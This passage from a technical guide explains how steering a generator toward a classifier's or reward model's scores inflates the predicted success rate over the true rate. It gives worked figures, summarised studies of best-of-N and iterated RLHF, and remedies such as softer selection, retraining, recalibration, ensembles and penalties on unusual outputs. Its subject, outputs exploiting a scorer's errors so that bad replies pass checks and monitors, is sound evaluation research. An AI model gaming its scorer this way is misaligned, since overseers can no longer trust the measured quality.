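For steering, the evaluator has to compare the true success rate at several strengths. From strength 1 to strength 4, the pass rate of the customer replies rises 32 points, from 60% to 92%, while the true success rate rises 17 points, from 55% to 72%. Steering clearly helps, but a little less than half of the rise in the pass rate comes from the gap between the two rates growing from 5 points to 20.

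Strength 3 is a better choice than strength 4 because it has the same true success rate and a smaller gap, 13 points instead of 20. Strength 4 makes the classifier less useful for monitoring, since more of the bad replies probably pass.

In practice the evaluator has only estimates, and 200 labels per strength are too few to distinguish the success rates at strengths 2, 3 and 4. If a difference of a few percentage points matters little, strength 2 is a reasonable choice because it has the smallest gap of the three. If it does matter, the next labels should go to strengths 2 and 3, since strength 4 would have to beat strength 3 clearly to justify its larger gap. Raters should also answer the general quality question at each strength, in case steering makes replies friendlier but less helpful.

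Training on the classifier's scores requires the same comparison between saved versions of the generator. Mistakes in training are harder to undo, as the retraining experiments below show.

### Remedies

Some remedies correct the predicted success rate without changing the outputs, while others change which outputs the system produces and may leave the prediction wrong.

#### Stopping earlier or selecting more softly

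The simplest remedy is to optimize less strongly for the classifier's score. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Dubois and colleagues in which best-of-N sampling got worse beyond 16 candidates. A quarter of the labels in that study were wrong, which is about how often real raters disagree. Generating fewer candidates also saves computing time, so the only extra work is labelling outputs at several optimization strengths to find the right one.

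Another option is the softer selection rule described earlier. Khalaf and colleagues study a version that allows finer control between ordinary sampling and strict selection. In the robot experiments, Khattar and colleagues chose candidate $i$, with score $R_i$, with probability

$$p_i \propto e^{\beta R_i/\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ reflects how much scores vary among the candidates and $\beta$ sets the strictness. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random. At $\beta = 16$, a candidate whose score is one $\sigma$ higher almost always wins, but a lead of a tenth of $\sigma$ makes it only about five times as likely, so the rule differs from strict selection mainly when scores are close.

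When the arm responded too weakly, this setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and reduced episodes with violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. When object positions were noisy, it raised safe completion by only about one point. These differences in completion are within the margin of error, and no setting was best for every kind of error. Soft selection is easy enough to try, but the evidence for it here is modest.

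#### Relabelling guided outputs and retraining

A classifier trained on guided outputs can learn to recognise the bad ones it used to pass. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this with a small language model. In each round, the latest generator answered 1,000 instructions, and a much larger reward model labelled the answers in place of human raters. The researchers then trained a new scorer and used it to train the generator again.

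In the first round, the larger model's score collapsed once training had moved the generator far from its starting point. In the fourth round, that score stayed positive at similar distances, and the gap between the two scores had narrowed. Most methods improved little after the third round, and no method fully closed the gap.

Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. Training only on the latest 1,000 instructions also gave a large improvement over the first round, so the benefit didn't come only from having more data. The starting point for each round of training mattered more. Restarting from the original generator was most reliable, while continuing from the latest one often failed because a generator that had overfitted to a poor scorer rarely recovered.

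Each use of the remedy requires new labels and two rounds of training, and pooling makes the scorer's training longer every time. The study also used no human raters. If the large reward model misjudges some kinds of output, the new scorer will learn the same errors, and the measured gap will still narrow.

#### Recalibrating on guided outputs

Recalibration replaces each score with the success rate that raters found at that score. For the customer replies at strength 4, the new prediction would be 77% for a passing reply and 20% for a failing one. The average over all the replies is then 72%, so the gap disappears. The replies themselves don't change, and a correction that keeps the order of the scores can't improve best-of-N selection.

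The correction is also valid at only one guidance strength. At strength 5, where 97% of replies pass, it would predict a success rate of 75%, but the true rate is 61%. An evaluator who trusted the correction would think strength 5 was the best setting.

A correction can change the outputs if it changes the order of the scores. Khattar and colleagues combined safety and task progress into one score, and fitted new weights for the two parts. In one group of tasks, results got worse with more candidates under the original weights but improved under the new ones. Across all tasks not used for fitting, the rate of safe completion rose only slightly with one simulator error (from 52.3% to 53.9%) and fell with another.

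#### Combining several classifiers

Averaging several classifiers cancels some of their errors. In the earlier example with 100 candidates, where merit and error had equal variance, the winner had an expected merit of 1.77. Averaging four classifiers with independent errors would raise this to about 2.24 and cut the overprediction from 1.77 to 0.56. If the four classifiers shared half of their error variance, the expected merit would be 1.97, and adding more classifiers could not raise it above 2.05.

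Wolf and colleagues found no significant benefit from averaging the scorers of successive rounds when the scorers had 70 million parameters. With 160 million parameters, averaging and a more cautious rule that takes the lowest score both came close to the results of pooling all the labels. The system has to run every scorer on every output, which multiplies the computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less computation, such as several small output layers on one shared network, but sharing a network probably makes the layers' errors more alike.

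#### Penalising unusual outputs

If a classifier makes its worst mistakes on outputs unlike its training data, subtracting a penalty for being unusual should help. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the generator's typical answers. The network does this poorly on unusual answers, and the size of its error, $\alpha$, serves as the penalty:

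$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} - \lambda\alpha$$

They selected among answers to school mathematics problems with up to 512 candidates.

| Selection by | Best accuracy | Accuracy with 512 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| Both | 82.6% | 81.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline. It needs no labels for training, and computing it takes about as much compute as scoring the answer. But most of the benefit came from preferring typical answers, with little help from the reward model. On two sets of harder questions, the penalty alone did better than the penalty and reward model combined. On one of them, the gap was 11 points with 512 candidates. The reward model was therefore making the selection worse, and labels on the selected answers would have shown that it was unfit for this use.

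Typical answers to a mathematics problem are often correct, which favours this method. In protein design, the aim is to find something better than the known examples, so the same penalty could remove the best candidates. The weight $\lambda$ also needs tuning on labelled outputs.

Other penalties apply to the generator's whole distribution of outputs. Reinforcement learning commonly subtracts an amount from the reward that grows as an output becomes more likely than it was under the original generator. Yu and colleagues argue that limits on the whole distribution are too conservative because they discourage every unusual output, including those the scorer rates correctly. But a weak limit may not be enough. Wolf and colleagues used a small penalty of this kind, and the first-round generator still collapsed. Khalaf and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training could fail when the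 scorer's errors were heavy-tailed. The distance penalty on the codes in Bing and Shao's text generator also needed the right strength, since accuracy fell again when the penalty was too strong.

#### What each remedy repairs

| Remedy | Predicted success rate | Outputs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop earlier or select softly | Usually less inflated, but not corrected | Better if guidance was too strong | Labels at several strengths |
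| Relabel and retrain | Closer to the true rate | Better, with smaller gains each round | New labels and training |
| Recalibrate on guided outputs | Corrected at one strength | Unchanged if the order of scores stays the same | New labels after each change |
| Combine classifiers | Less inflated, except for shared errors | Somewhat better if errors differ | Running several models |
| Penalise unusual outputs | Not corrected | Better if the classifier fails mainly on unusual outputs | Tuning, and some good outputs lost |

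If the only problem is a misleading predicted success rate, the developer only needs to recalibrate. If the outputs are getting worse, the developer should first reduce the guidance strength, which takes effect immediately, and then decide whether the possible gain justifies retraining. After any of these changes, the evaluator needs new labels because the classifier's old error rates may no longer apply.

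### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a claim that steering worked:

- the question that raters answered, the number of raters per output, and their agreement;
- the generator, the prompts, the method and strength of guidance, and any filter applied before labelling;
- the classifier, its training data, and whether it guided the outputs it scored;
- whether the prediction is a pass rate (with its threshold) or a mean predicted probability;
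- how the evaluator chose the outputs to label, how many there were, and any weights;
- the predicted rate, the true success rate and the gap, with intervals, for unguided outputs and for each strength tested;
- the true and false positive rates on the guided outputs, and the share that raters found good overall.

When a classifier is used to rank systems, the report should also give the number of systems compared with human ratings and how closely the classifier's ranking agrees with the human one. When it is used as a filter, the report should give the share of good outputs it rejects and the failure rate among the outputs it passes.

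### When to measure again

A measured gap applies to one combination of generator, classifier, prompts and raters. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, concludes that applying scorers to new prompts, new responses and new generators remains the central obstacle in reward modelling. The evaluator should label a new sample whenever:

- the developer retrains or replaces the generator, or changes its instructions;
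- the guidance method, its strength or the number of candidates changes;
- the developer retrains or recalibrates the classifier, or moves its threshold;
- the system starts receiving different prompts, for example from a new product or in another language;
- the criterion or the group of raters changes, or a provider updates a language model that serves as judge.

A sudden change in the pass rate or in the distribution of scores is also a reason to measure again. Stable scores are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a steered generator can keep the same pass rate while bad outputs replace good ones. Labelling a small random sample at regular intervals can detect this replacement, though 100 labels will reveal only large changes.
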